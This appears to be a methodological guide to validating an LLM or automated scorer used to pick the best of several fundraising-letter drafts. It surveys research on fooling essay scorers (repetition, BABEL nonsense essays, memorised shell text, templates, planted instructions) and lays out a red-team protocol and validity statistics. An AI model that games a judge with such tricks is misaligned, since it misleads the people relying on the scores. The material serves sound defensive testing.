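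| – | Agreement and flattery | A helpful reply takes the reader's view seriously | The reader is wrong |
| – | Claims of the text's own quality | It hardly does, and may signal failure | From the start |
| – | The judge's own output | A capable model often writes well | Someone else has written something better |

### Regressing the score on simple features

The charity can use published lists to decide what to look for, but its own scorer may behave differently. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Higgins and Heilman tried simple tricks on three engines for grading short answers. The tricks affected some engines much more than others, and knowing an engine's design was not enough to tell whether it was vulnerable.

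One way to test a scorer is to check whether a feature still predicts the proxy score among texts that people rate equally. Suppose the charity has four letters.

| Letter | Human rating | Words | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 200 | 60 |
| B | 3 | 300 | 66 |
| C | 5 | 300 | 74 |
| D | 5 | 400 | 80 |

A regression on length alone gives 10 points for every extra 100 words. But the longer letters are also better on average, so some of those points are deserved. A and B have the same rating, and the extra 100 words in B go with 6 more points. B and C have the same length, and a rating two points higher goes with 8 more points, or 4 for each point of rating. A regression on both variables finds exactly this:

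proxy score = 36 + 4 × human rating + 6 × (words / 100)

So 100 extra words raise a letter's score more than a whole point of human rating does.

Real letters won't fit a formula exactly, and the charity would want a few hundred of them. It can add other features, such as the number of bullet points, the number of compliments to the reader, and whether the judge's own model wrote the text. Best-of-N compares drafts for one prompt, so the charity should also subtract each prompt's average from every variable before running the regression. Otherwise a feature such as length may seem to matter only because the prompts that call for longer letters also get higher scores.

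Noisy human ratings can make a fair scorer look biased. A single rating captures only part of a letter's true quality, so if better letters tend to be longer, length helps predict quality even after accounting for the rating. Even if a scorer measured true quality perfectly and ignored length, the regression would give length a coefficient of ρ(1 − r) / (1 − ρ²r), where r is the reliability of the ratings, ρ is the correlation between length and true quality, and all variables are in standard deviations. With ρ at .5, the coefficient is .16 if r is .74, as for one rating of a GRE issue essay, and .32 if r is .42, as for one rating of drafts that are half as varied. Averaging eight ratings of each such draft would reduce it to about .09. A small coefficient based on one rating per letter is therefore not enough for the charity to conclude that its scorer has a length bias.

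The opposite error occurs when raters share the scorer's bias. If the raters gave long letters an undeserved extra point, holding the ratings fixed hides that point because the ratings already include it. A scorer that copied the raters' preference for length exactly would show no length effect.

Features that occur together are also hard to separate with regression. If the longest letters have the most bullet points, the data may not show whether the score rewards length or bullet points. Attali and Burstein warn that in engines with many correlated features, the same feature can raise the score in one fitted formula and lower it in another.

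### Editing one feature and rescoring

Editing a letter can separate features that usually occur together. The charity changes a letter's layout to bullet points, keeps the content and length the same, and scores it again. A language model making this edit may also smooth the wording, which can change the score by itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite the edited version to remove the feature, and they compare the two rewritten versions. If a letter scores 70 originally, 75 with bullets and 72 when rewritten back into prose, the bullets added 3 points and the rewording added the other 2.

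Here are the results for five letters, with the version that most readers preferred.

| Letter | With bullets | Rewritten as prose | Difference | Readers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 72 | +3 | Bullets |
| B | 71 | 66 | +5 | Prose |
| C | 68 | 69 | −1 | Prose |
| D | 80 | 76 | +4 | Bullets |
| E | 74 | 70 | +4 | Prose |

Bullets add 3 points on average. The version with bullets scores higher for four of the five letters, but readers prefer it for only two. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the first figure, 80%, the skew. They also report how often the scores differ from readers' preferences, which here is 40% of the time (letters B and E). Both figures are useful because bullets could raise scores as often as readers prefer them, but in the wrong letters. Whether 3 points matters depends on how far apart the drafts' scores are. If the proxy scores of sixteen drafts have a standard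 deviation of 5 points, adding 3 would lift a middling draft from about eighth place to about fifth.

The readers' verdict is essential because most edits change more than one thing. Adding jargon makes a letter harder to understand, and removing hedges can turn a true statement into a false one. Length is especially hard to hold constant. For biases other than length, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* allows one answer in a pair to be up to twice as long as the other. That limit rules out extreme cases, but a judge that favors long answers could still appear to favor confident ones if those are longer.

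A small edit can leave the score unchanged even when the scorer rewards the feature being edited. Cahill and colleagues report that Bejar and three co-authors replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater rewards rare words, but its score did not change for 80–90% of the essays. It is safer to test several amounts of a feature, such as one, three and ten compliments to the donor. Two features may also affect the score only in combination, and single edits won't reveal this. For example, confident claims might raise the score only when they appear under headings.

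An edit shows how a feature would change the score, but not how often the feature occurs. A scorer might add 20 points for a letter in verse, but this won't affect the charity's choice if the model never writes one. Regression has the advantage here because it uses drafts the model produced. The charity should count how often each feature appears in its drafts before deciding which biases to worry about.

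It should also repeat all the tests after any repair. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on edited pairs with the exaggerated version labeled as worse, and the models still contradicted people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that correcting for length can make a reward model rely more on flattery or confidence, which retesting only length would miss.

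Both procedures can only test features that someone has thought of. To find others, people can read the letters whose proxy scores are much higher than expected from their human ratings and note what those letters have in common. Some of these patterns will be accidental, so each needs an edit test on letters the readers have not seen.

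## Trying to fool the scorer before relying on it

The texts that a scorer overrates most may be rare in an ordinary pool of drafts, but best-of-N tends to pick them whenever they turn up. Testing organisations have looked for such texts by trying to fool their own essay scorers, and critics have tried to fool them too. The charity can learn from these attempts because a trick that works reveals something the scorer doesn't check, and an ordinary draft can accidentally score too high for the same reason.

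### Experts who knew how e-rater worked

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to fool an early version of e-rater, seven years before ETS began using it on the GRE. The compendium edited by Wendler and Bridgeman gives the details. Twenty-seven people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. They received a description of e-rater's methods and the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, they had to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and explain their reasoning. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, scored the resulting 63 essays, and so did e-rater.

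The readers' scores correlated .82 with each other but only .42 and .37 with e-rater's. E-rater came within a point of a human reader on about 65% of the attack essays, down from 93% in an earlier study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students writing in good faith. The rate at which two humans came within a point of each other fell only from 99% to 92%. A scorer's high agreement with human readers on everyday writing is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle writing designed to exploit it.

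Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, eight of them by two points or more on a six-point scale. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did so, and none by more than two points. The writers' tricks probably don't explain all 26 successes, because e-rater gave few very high or very low scores at the time and would have overrated many bad essays anyway. But this should also have made good essays easy to underrate, and the writers mostly failed at that.

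Best-of-N would work better if the scorer underrated excellent letters instead of overrating poor ones. If it underrates an excellent letter, the charity can usually send another that is nearly as good, but if it badly overrates a poor letter, the charity sends that letter.

The most effective tricks were repeating the same paragraphs several times and repeating one paragraph with a reworded opening, a few new key words and the other sentences reordered. Other writers got higher marks than they deserved for rambling or illogical essays by using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. ETS later added filters for repetition and for essays that share few words with the question, and repetitive essays now go straight to human raters. These filters don't catch illogical essays written in good prose.

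### Machine-made essays

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program called BABEL that turns up to three keywords into an essay of elaborate nonsense. Perelman and three undergraduates built it in 2014, working largely from ETS's published account of e-rater's features. They finished in four weeks, meeting once a week. One BABEL essay, which includes the sentence "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life," received 6 out of 6 from e-rater.

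BABEL essays also got high scores from three other engines. In 2014 Education Week reprinted one that had scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile. Perelman submitted 38 essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4, and 16 got the top mark. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, because Perelman had shuffled together the paragraphs of two shorter essays. This is consistent with e-rater's known tendency to score longer essays higher, but Perelman doesn't give the lengths of the other 22 essays, so we can't check whether they were shorter.

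In a study for ETS, Cahill and colleagues generated more than 106,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none of them set off its existing warnings. A 2016 version gave lower scores to many essays on three of the tasks, but its scores on the other two hardly changed.

The team then trained a classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from essays by real candidates with similar e-rater scores. It used only the features that e-rater already computed, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 essays it hadn't seen. E-rater's formula treats rare words as a sign of quality, so BABEL's vocabulary raised its scores. The classifier could learn to recognize BABEL by that same vocabulary, because every BABEL essay had a rarer vocabulary than any of the real candidates' essays.

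A detector is useful only if it rarely flags honest essays. When Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from live exams, it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. Human raters had already judged 58 of these unscorable and had given 31 a score of 1 and one a score of 2, so hardly any candidate would lose a deserved score.

Perelman objects that the flag "solves a problem that does not exist", because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. Candidates can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and Perelman expects the flag to miss essays written that way. Cahill and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They called BABEL an extreme case, and thought that an essay with some nonsense among reasonable sentences might be harder to detect. They see security as a repeating cycle in which someone finds a trick, developers block it, and people look for another.

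They also tried a more general defence, which measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning, averaged over all pairs of words. BABEL essays were generally less cohesive by this measure on every task. On four tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive human ones. On the fifth, which asks candidates to compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably, so any cut-off strict enough to catch most BABEL essays would also flag some human ones.

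Perelman is right that the flag detects one program's output and does not change the scoring formula. The flag would not help the charity, whose model will never write like BABEL. The formula still ignores meaning, so fluent sentences with little content can score higher than they should.

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models from 2023 and 2024 write 200 essays each on two GRE questions, without asking them to fool the scorer. E-rater scored the essays, as did professional GRE raters who didn't know that machines had written any of them. E-rater gave every model a higher average score than the human raters did. GPT-4o's essays averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from humans. Those of the weakest model, an early version of Llama, averaged 4.04 from e-rater and 1.82 from humans.

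Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that people who write polished essays often reason well too, while a language model can produce polish without the reasoning. Hao adds that the results don't mean e-rater is flawed, since it learned from human essays. That is a fair defence of using e-rater to score exams, but not of using it to choose between a model's drafts.

If e-rater gave every machine-written essay the same bonus, best-of-N would still pick the same essay. A bigger worry is that e-rater barely distinguished between essays by the same model. Humans gave 49.5% of GPT-4's essays a 4 and 48% a 5, while e-rater gave 98% of them a 5. Unrounded scores would break these ties, but perhaps by rewarding small differences in polish that no longer have much to do with quality.

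### Memorised passages

Exam candidates can't use BABEL, but they can memorise shell text, which consists of topic-neutral passages that fit into almost any essay. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, ran a program for detecting shell text on more than 200,000 GRE essays. After checking its results against the judgement of two scoring experts, they used it to select essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell text had affected the original scores, although those scores were more lenient than the new ones. GRE scores rest on human ratings, so this result suggests that trained readers can discount shell text, but it doesn't show whether e-rater can.

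*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) examines why e-rater's scores diverged from human scores for some groups of candidates, including those from mainland China, where coaching schools teach memorised passages, or shell text. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a blog post by a test-preparation writer at TOEFL Resources, quotes the study's findings on shell text. Human raters recognised it by generic statements, paragraphs that all open with the same sentence pattern, and a loss of cohesion once the memorised sentences run out. ETS trains raters to treat shell text neutrally and look for the candidate's own ideas. E-rater has no such training and, according to the report, "may be overscoring" essays that rely on it. That caution is justified, because shell text need not explain the whole gap. In an earlier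 account of the research, included in Wendler and Bridgeman, expert raters reread the essays on which people and e-rater had disagreed most and concluded that e-rater was also too lenient on language errors and too generous to long essays.

Ramineni and Williamson also found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might decide, for example, that an essay with no ideas of its own can't get more than a 3, however well it reads. In a weighted sum, enough good vocabulary and organisation can make up for the missing ideas. The charity can add such rules outside the scorer. For instance, it can reject every draft without a donation request, then rank the rest.

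A template goes further than shell text by supplying a complete essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built for the Pearson Test of English, for which templates are widely available online. Experts labelled 319 answers by how heavily each relied on templates. The detector compares each answer with a list of known templates and with the question, and measures how much of the text matches neither. Developers can add a new template to the list without retraining the model.

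In a test on 106 answers, the detector caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With only 51 such answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. People also find the task hard. In a separate set of 4,000 answers, two raters agreed only 77% of the time on whether an answer used a template. Raters tend to assume a template is original when they first see it, and recognise it only after several candidates have used nearly the same words.

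Every time Pearson released a new version of the detector, the share of answers it flagged rose sharply and then declined over the following months. Recent answers and online forums showed that candidates had switched to new templates. The detector did make some of the real skill necessary again. Samant and colleagues saw more online coaches warn that a template alone wouldn't earn a high score, and that candidates also had to address the question in correct English.

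Language models have stock phrases too. Zhong and colleagues found that essays by one model on the same question generally shared more wording than essays by different people. The charity can search for phrases that recur in drafts for unrelated prompts and check whether they are more common in the winning drafts than in the others. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so filtering out these phrases won't lead it to produce new ones. During training, though, the model can learn phrases that get past the filter, much as the coaches did.

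Changing the task is another defence. ETS wrote variants of its GRE questions that ask about a specific aspect of the topic, partly because memorised answers worked too well on the older, more general questions. The charity could likewise ask for letters about a specific project and its results, which would leave less room for sentences that fit any appeal.

### Controlled edits

Controlled edits can show which features of a deceptive essay raised its score, since such an essay differs from an honest one in many ways at once. According to Cahill and colleagues, Higgins and Heilman tried to fool three engines in 2014 by making answers longer, copying words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary. The engines were the best open-source entries in a competition for scoring short answers, but some were still vulnerable.

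The synonym test by Bejar and three co-authors left 80–90% of e-rater's scores unchanged. Perelman objects that it replaced at most ten words in a 200-word essay, whereas BABEL uses rare words throughout. The two results are compatible if replacing a few words has a small effect. Rounding can hide small effects. If e-rater reports whole numbers and its unrounded scores are evenly spread, adding 0.15 points to every essay would change the reported score of only 15% of them. The test's result is therefore compatible with an average gain of 0.1 to 0.2 points. A gain of that size wouldn't matter much to an exam candidate, but it could change which of sixteen similar drafts is selected, because the best two may be only about 0.2 points apart.

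In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer that grades short answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers are about situations at work or in study, such as a quarrel between two project leaders. A language model judges whether an answer shows particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression formula turns these judgements into a score. Walsh and Ivan made several additions to each of 545 answers and scored them again. The effect size d is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

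| Addition to the answer | Average words | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| The whole answer again | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Repetition, the most effective trick against e-rater in 2001, lowered scores here. Ravindran and Choi had found that the same edit raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale on a scorer built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The two systems grade different kinds of writing, so the contrast doesn't prove that judges based on language models are immune to repetition. It does show that an edit that raises scores on one scorer may lower them on another.

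The scorer also handled answers to the wrong question well. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. Irrelevant answers still averaged 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill. A letter about the wrong project might similarly get some credit for having the general qualities of a good appeal.

Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test. They examined one scorer and one stock phrase, and they didn't have people grade the edited answers, so the study doesn't show how much the scores should have changed. The stock phrase may have deserved some credit, since respect for others is relevant to many of the questions.

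The effect of 0.16 would be larger in best-of-N, because Walsh and Ivan deliberately chose answers from across the whole range of scores, which gave them a large standard deviation of 1.17 points. Sixteen drafts by one model might have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so the 0.17 points that the stock phrase added would be more than 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would raise a draft's chance of being selected from 6% to about 12%. The benefit could be smaller for the best drafts, because the phrase narrowed the spread of scores, which means weak answers gained more than strong ones.

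Language models that grade text can also be swayed by instructions inside it. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) evaluated this risk for Estonia's school essays in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*.

### An attack protocol

The charity can combine these methods to test its own scorer. It should start with people, because they can think of tricks that aren't on any list. The charity gives several attackers the rubric and everything it knows about the scorer, and they work separately. At least one should have had no part in building or choosing the scorer. As in the study by Powers and colleagues, each attacker writes letters that should score too high and records why before seeing any scores. A language model can help by writing many variations on each idea.

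When a letter succeeds, the charity should turn the trick behind it into an edit and apply it to ordinary drafts. Walsh and Ivan's sampling method works well for this. They divided the range of scores into ten equal bands and took up to two answers from each band for every question. This ensures that the sample includes high-scoring drafts, which are the ones the charity might send. About 500 drafts are enough to estimate d to within roughly 0.1. With 100 drafts the margin is about 0.2, which is good enough to find serious weaknesses.

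As with any edit test, the charity should try each trick at more than one strength and have two raters grade the original and edited letters without knowing which is which. A trick is a bigger problem the more it raises the proxy score beyond what the human ratings justify.

The charity can then combine these results with a count of how often its model uses each trick unprompted. Suppose the proxy scores of drafts for one prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the tests give the results below. The last column is calculated for best-of-16, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that a trick is equally likely to appear in good and bad drafts.

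| Trick | Change in proxy score | Change in human rating | Share of drafts | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole letter repeated | +10 | −2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Exaggerated claim about results | +5 | −1.5 | 4% | 15% |
| Extra compliments to the donor | +4 | −0.3 | 30% | 62% |

Repeating a whole letter affects the score most but does no harm, because the model never does it. The exaggerated claim deserves the most attention. It appears in one draft in 25, but in about one in seven of the letters the charity would send. The compliments would appear in most of those letters, though each does little damage.

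These priorities would change if the charity trained its model on the score. Training can make a rare trick common, so a trick's rarity in today's drafts would offer little protection. Repetition would then become a serious risk if the model ever produced it. A larger N has a similar but milder effect, since it gives rare tricks more chances to appear.

After fixing a weakness, the charity should test the scorer again with attacks that the person who fixed it hasn't seen. Otherwise the fix may work only on the original examples, just as a template detector built from last year's templates may miss new ones. The charity should also run any new filter on a large set of ordinary drafts, as Cahill and colleagues did with exam essays, to see how many good letters it would reject.

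A scorer that resists every trick on the list may still fail on a trick that isn't on it. ETS already had warnings for repetitive or off-topic essays when BABEL appeared, but none of them flagged a BABEL essay. The charity also can't use the scorer's success rate against known tricks to estimate the risk from unknown ones, because the known tricks aren't a random sample of all possible tricks.

The overlap between two attackers' lists gives a rough idea of how many tricks remain. Suppose one attacker finds 12 that work, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second attacker found half of the first one's tricks, so perhaps those 10 are about half of all the tricks there are. That would make 20 in total. The two attackers have found 16 of them, which would leave 4. The true total is probably higher, because both attackers will have found the easy ones.

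The charity can also use best-of-N to find some of the drafts that fool the scorer. It can generate several hundred drafts for each of a few prompts, many more than usual, and have raters read the ten with the highest proxy scores alongside ten chosen at random. If the top ten are no better than the random ones, the scorer is rewarding something other than quality, even if no one can identify what. The result applies only to the model that wrote the drafts, so the charity needs to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

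## Deciding whether the scores are valid enough to use

A determined attacker can find some weakness in any scorer, so the charity has to decide whether the scores are good enough for choosing letters. Testing organisations face the same decision before they use an engine to grade live exams, and for a long time they looked mainly at how closely the engine agreed with human raters.

### From agreement to a validity argument

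This habit fitted an old idea of validity. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates", and Ellis Page took a similar view of his proxes twenty years later. But a measure can correlate with grades for the wrong reason, as word count does on short timed essays.

In 1989, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, defined validity more broadly, as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take because of it. On this view, no test is valid in itself. An essay score might be good evidence for placing a student in a writing class but poor evidence for refusing that student a degree. Messick also described two ways a score can fail. It can depend on features irrelevant to the construct (the quality the test is meant to measure), such as long words, or it can leave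 out part of the construct, as when a scoring engine doesn't check whether an argument is coherent.

Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure called the validity argument. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down every step of reasoning from the text to the decision, then looks for evidence on the steps that seem weakest. The usual steps are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and use, and many testers add consequences.

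Scoring is the step from a text to a number that reflects how well the text meets the rubric. Agreement with human raters, edit tests and attacks all provide evidence for this step. Agreement is incomplete evidence because people and programs may reach the same number differently. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) describe human rating as a recursive process of interpreting a text and judging it against criteria or other texts, which is very different from adding up weighted features. A rater and a program can therefore agree on most essays and still disagree badly on an unusual one.

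Generalisation is the claim that the score would be much the same on another occasion. A GRE candidate should get a similar score for an essay on a different question. The charity's LLM judge should rank the drafts in nearly the same order if it runs twice or if someone rewords its instructions, and it should work as well for a flood appeal as for a library fund.

Extrapolation is the inference from a test score to performance outside the test. Universities care about how candidates will write in a graduate programme, where they have weeks to work and can use a library. The charity cares about how donors respond to a letter, but a rater who works carefully through sixteen drafts reads differently from a donor opening the post.

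The last two steps concern what people do with the score. An admissions officer can weigh a GRE writing score against grades and references, but best-of-16 selects on the score alone. Once the score is used routinely, students may practise whatever the engine rewards, and the charity's staff may stop reading the letters they send.

Near-perfect agreement with raters supports only the first of these steps, and strong evidence there can't make up for a lack of it later.

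The field's main rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, adopts this approach. Three American organisations have published it jointly since 1966: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association, and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition is free to read in their *Open Access Files*. It defines validity in terms of how scores are interpreted and used, and treats fairness as a foundation of testing alongside validity and reliability. Its brief guidance on automated scoring says that developers who use an algorithm to score complex responses should document what responses at each score level look like and give the theoretical and empirical grounds for using the algorithm.

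A committee named by the three organisations in June 2024 is revising the *Standards* (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). NCME's *President's Message* for June 2026 described the revision as on track for public comment in early autumn, but did not describe what the draft would require of AI. The 2014 edition applies until the revision is final. NCME has also set up a separate task force on responsible AI, which has discussed producing briefs and checklists and helping AI and data science professionals understand the principles of measurement, according to NCME's message for August. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026) offers US state education agencies guidance on using AI in their exams.

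### Four numerical rules

A validity argument doesn't specify how much agreement is enough. Most programmes take their limits from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). The framework calls for five kinds of evidence: that the engine's abilities suit the purpose of the test, that it agrees with human raters, that its scores are related to independent measures, that they generalise across tasks and test forms, and that the consequences are acceptable for candidates as a whole and for subgroups. It is best known for four rules.

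The engine's scores should have both a correlation and a quadratic weighted kappa of at least .70 with human scores. At a correlation of .70, the engine's scores account for about half of the variance in human scores (.70² = .49). At lower correlations, more of the variance is error than signal. Kappa is included because a uniform shift in the scores doesn't change the correlation.

Agreement between engine and human should also be no more than .10 below agreement between two humans. If two human raters correlate .90 on an easy task, an engine that correlates .72 with a human passes the first rule, although it is a much worse rater than the person it would replace.

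The engine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. An engine that scores everyone slightly too high lifts some candidates over a pass mark, and its scores no longer mean the same as those from human raters. This matters less in best-of-N, where adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which response is selected.

For subgroups of candidates, the limit on the average difference is 0.10. The overall average can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose an engine scores a tenth of the candidates 0.60 standard deviations too high and everyone else 0.07 too low. The overall difference is then close to zero, so the engine passes the third rule.

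These limits are conventions, and an engine at .69 is hardly worse than one at .71. They are still widely used. The Texas Education Agency, for example, measured exact agreement, weighted kappa and standardised differences in its 2024 study of the state's hybrid scoring. But Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for exams in which an engine complements human raters. An LLM judge that picks a letter with no human involved has less protection against its own errors, so meeting the same limits is weaker evidence that its scores are valid enough to use.

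### What the GRE evaluation found

Before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) tested it this way on more than 750,000 essays. The paper compared three types of formula: one with separate weights for each question, one with the same weights for all questions, and one with common weights plus a constant for each question. The constant corrects for questions on which e-rater is too harsh or too generous on average, but it can't change the order of two essays on the same question.

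Overall agreement between e-rater and human raters passed, as the figures from Attali and colleagues would suggest, but some subgroup differences exceeded the limit of 0.10 standard deviations. E-rater scored essays by test takers from China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did, and essays by African American test takers up to 0.18 lower. If grades on the six-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, the first gap is as large as 0.6 points.

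We can't tell from such a gap alone whether the engine or the raters are wrong. For the essays from China, later work on memorised passages and the expert rereading of disputed essays both suggest that e-rater's scores were too high. For the essays by African American test takers, the engine might have penalised features that matter little to good writing, or the raters might have been lenient, and someone has to read the essays to find out which.

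ETS kept e-rater. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) explain in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* that the GRE compares e-rater's score with the human score as a check. A human therefore still determines the reported score, whereas averaging the two would have moved it away from the human score by half the difference between them. The same evidence counted against averaging e-rater's scores with human ones but allowed using them as a check, as Messick's definition of validity would lead us to expect.

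Drafts can be grouped by kind, much as essays can be grouped by the writer's country. Some open with a story, others open with a figure, and some may come from a different model. If the judge scores the five drafts that open with a story 0.60 standard deviations too high, one of them will often win when it shouldn't. The charity should therefore compare the judge's scores with human ratings separately for each kind of draft.

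### Accuracy against the true score

The first two rules share a weakness. They compare the engine with individual human ratings, so the result depends on how noisy those ratings are. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, demonstrated this with simulated data, in which they knew every true score. They created 10,000 responses, 25 scoring systems and 200 raters, whose agreement ranged from .40 in the worst group to .80 in the best. The same set of scores from one system correlated .69 with the average of two raters from the worst group and .86 with the average of two from the best.

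Comparing the engine with human agreement doesn't solve the problem, because noisy raters can make a mediocre engine look good. An engine that correlates .70 with the true score has a correlation with one rater of .70 times the square root of the correlation between raters. If raters correlate .40 with each other, the engine correlates .44 with a rater and appears to beat the humans. If they correlate .80, it correlates .63 with a rater and fails the second rule by a wide margin.

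PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, avoids this by measuring accuracy against the true score. Call the scorer's score M and the true score T. Then

PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

A scorer that gives every text its true score has a PRMSE of 1. One that gives every text the average true score has a PRMSE of 0, because its average squared error is the variance of T.

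Nobody can observe T, but the charity can estimate both parts of the fraction if two people have rated each text. A human rating H is the true score plus a random error e with variance σ². The gap between scorer and rater, M − H, therefore equals (M − T) − e. When we square this and average it over many texts, the product of the two terms averages zero, because the rater's error has nothing to do with the text or the scorer. This leaves

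average of (M − H)² = average of (M − T)² + σ²

By the same reasoning, the variance of H is the variance of T plus σ². Two ratings of one text differ only in their errors, so the average squared difference between them is 2σ².

Suppose ratings have a variance of 1.00, the average squared difference between two raters is .52, and the average squared difference between scorer and rater is .40. Then σ², the variance of the raters' errors, is .52/2, or .26, and the variance of the true scores is 1.00 − .26, or .74. The scorer's average squared error against the true scores is .40 − .26, or .14, so PRMSE is 1 − .14/.74, or .81. Comparing the scorer with single ratings instead gives 1 − .40/1.00, or .60, which is lower because it counts the raters' errors as the scorer's. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the single-rating figure for one system ranged from .43 to .71 depending on the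 raters, while PRMSE stayed between .76 and .82. The correct value was .80.

### A kappa of .86 and a PRMSE of .25

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) mentions an exam question on which an engine had a weighted kappa of .86 and a mean difference of .01. Those figures would normally be good enough for the engine to be used, but its proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) was only .25.

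Random noise in the ratings can't explain this combination. If human and machine scores have the same mean and spread, a kappa of .86 implies that the average squared gap between them is 28% of the variance of the ratings. The scorer therefore removes 72% of the squared error, and correcting for noise can only raise that figure. Unequal spreads could lower it to about 43%, still far above 25%. So the two statistics probably come from different ratings, or from raters who did not share one standard.

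Casabianca and colleagues don't give the cause, but one possible cause is that the engine learns from the first rater's scores and picks up that rater's habits. Suppose its scores correlate .86 with the first set of ratings and .27 with the second, and the two sets correlate .50 with each other. If all three have equal means and spreads, PRMSE is about .25, but kappa looks excellent because it uses only the first set. Loukina and colleagues advise checking that both sets of ratings have similar means, variances and agreement with the engine. This engine would fail the last check.

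There is less agreement on how high PRMSE should be. Casabianca and colleagues took one writing question from an English test for schoolchildren, on which 11,532 pupils had described a picture, and altered the engine's scores in several ways. They suggest .70 as a possible minimum, and say that anything between .70 and about .95 needs other evidence too, including how much the question counts. In the full test, the question contributed under 5% of the available points. Even when they added enough noise to cut PRMSE from .986 to .464, almost 97% of pupils stayed at the performance level that human scoring gave them. In a shortened test, where the question contributed nearly 9%, the figure was 90%. In best-of-16, selection depends entirely on the proxy score, so no other scores reduce the effect of its errors.

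PRMSE also penalises faults that don't matter for selection. Casabianca and colleagues break it down as

PRMSE = ρ² − δ² − ρ²(1 − γ)²

Here ρ is the correlation between the scorer's scores and the true scores, δ is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations of the true scores, and γ is the spread of the scorer's scores divided by the spread that would minimise its error. Four versions of the same engine's scores show how the parts behave.

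| Version of the scores | Correlation with true score | Weighted kappa | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .993 | .896 | .986 |
| Average shifted by 0.57 standard deviations | .993 | .783 | .661 |
| Spread increased by about half | .993 | .851 | .678 |
| Random noise added | .838 | .737 | .701 |

The noisy version has the highest PRMSE of the three altered ones and is the only one to reach .70, but it is the worst for best-of-N. Shifting or stretching scores doesn't change their order, so best-of-N would pick the same text with the second and third versions as with the original, but often a different one with the noisy version. The charity should therefore look at ρ², the first term, which it can calculate by squaring the judge's correlation with one rater and dividing by the correlation between two raters.

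It should also calculate PRMSE within prompts. Suppose 80% of the variance in the letters' true quality comes from differences between campaigns, because some causes are easier to write about. A judge that gives every draft for a campaign that campaign's average quality has a PRMSE of .80, even though its scores don't distinguish between the campaign's sixteen drafts. If each campaign's average is first subtracted from the scores and the ratings, this judge's PRMSE drops to zero.

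These estimates require many ratings. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts with two ratings each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above .65, and they warn that the texts must be a random sample. Rating 1,000 letters twice takes 100 hours at three minutes a reading. The charity's raters may correlate only about .42 on similar drafts, so it would need more.

### Comparing the score with other writing

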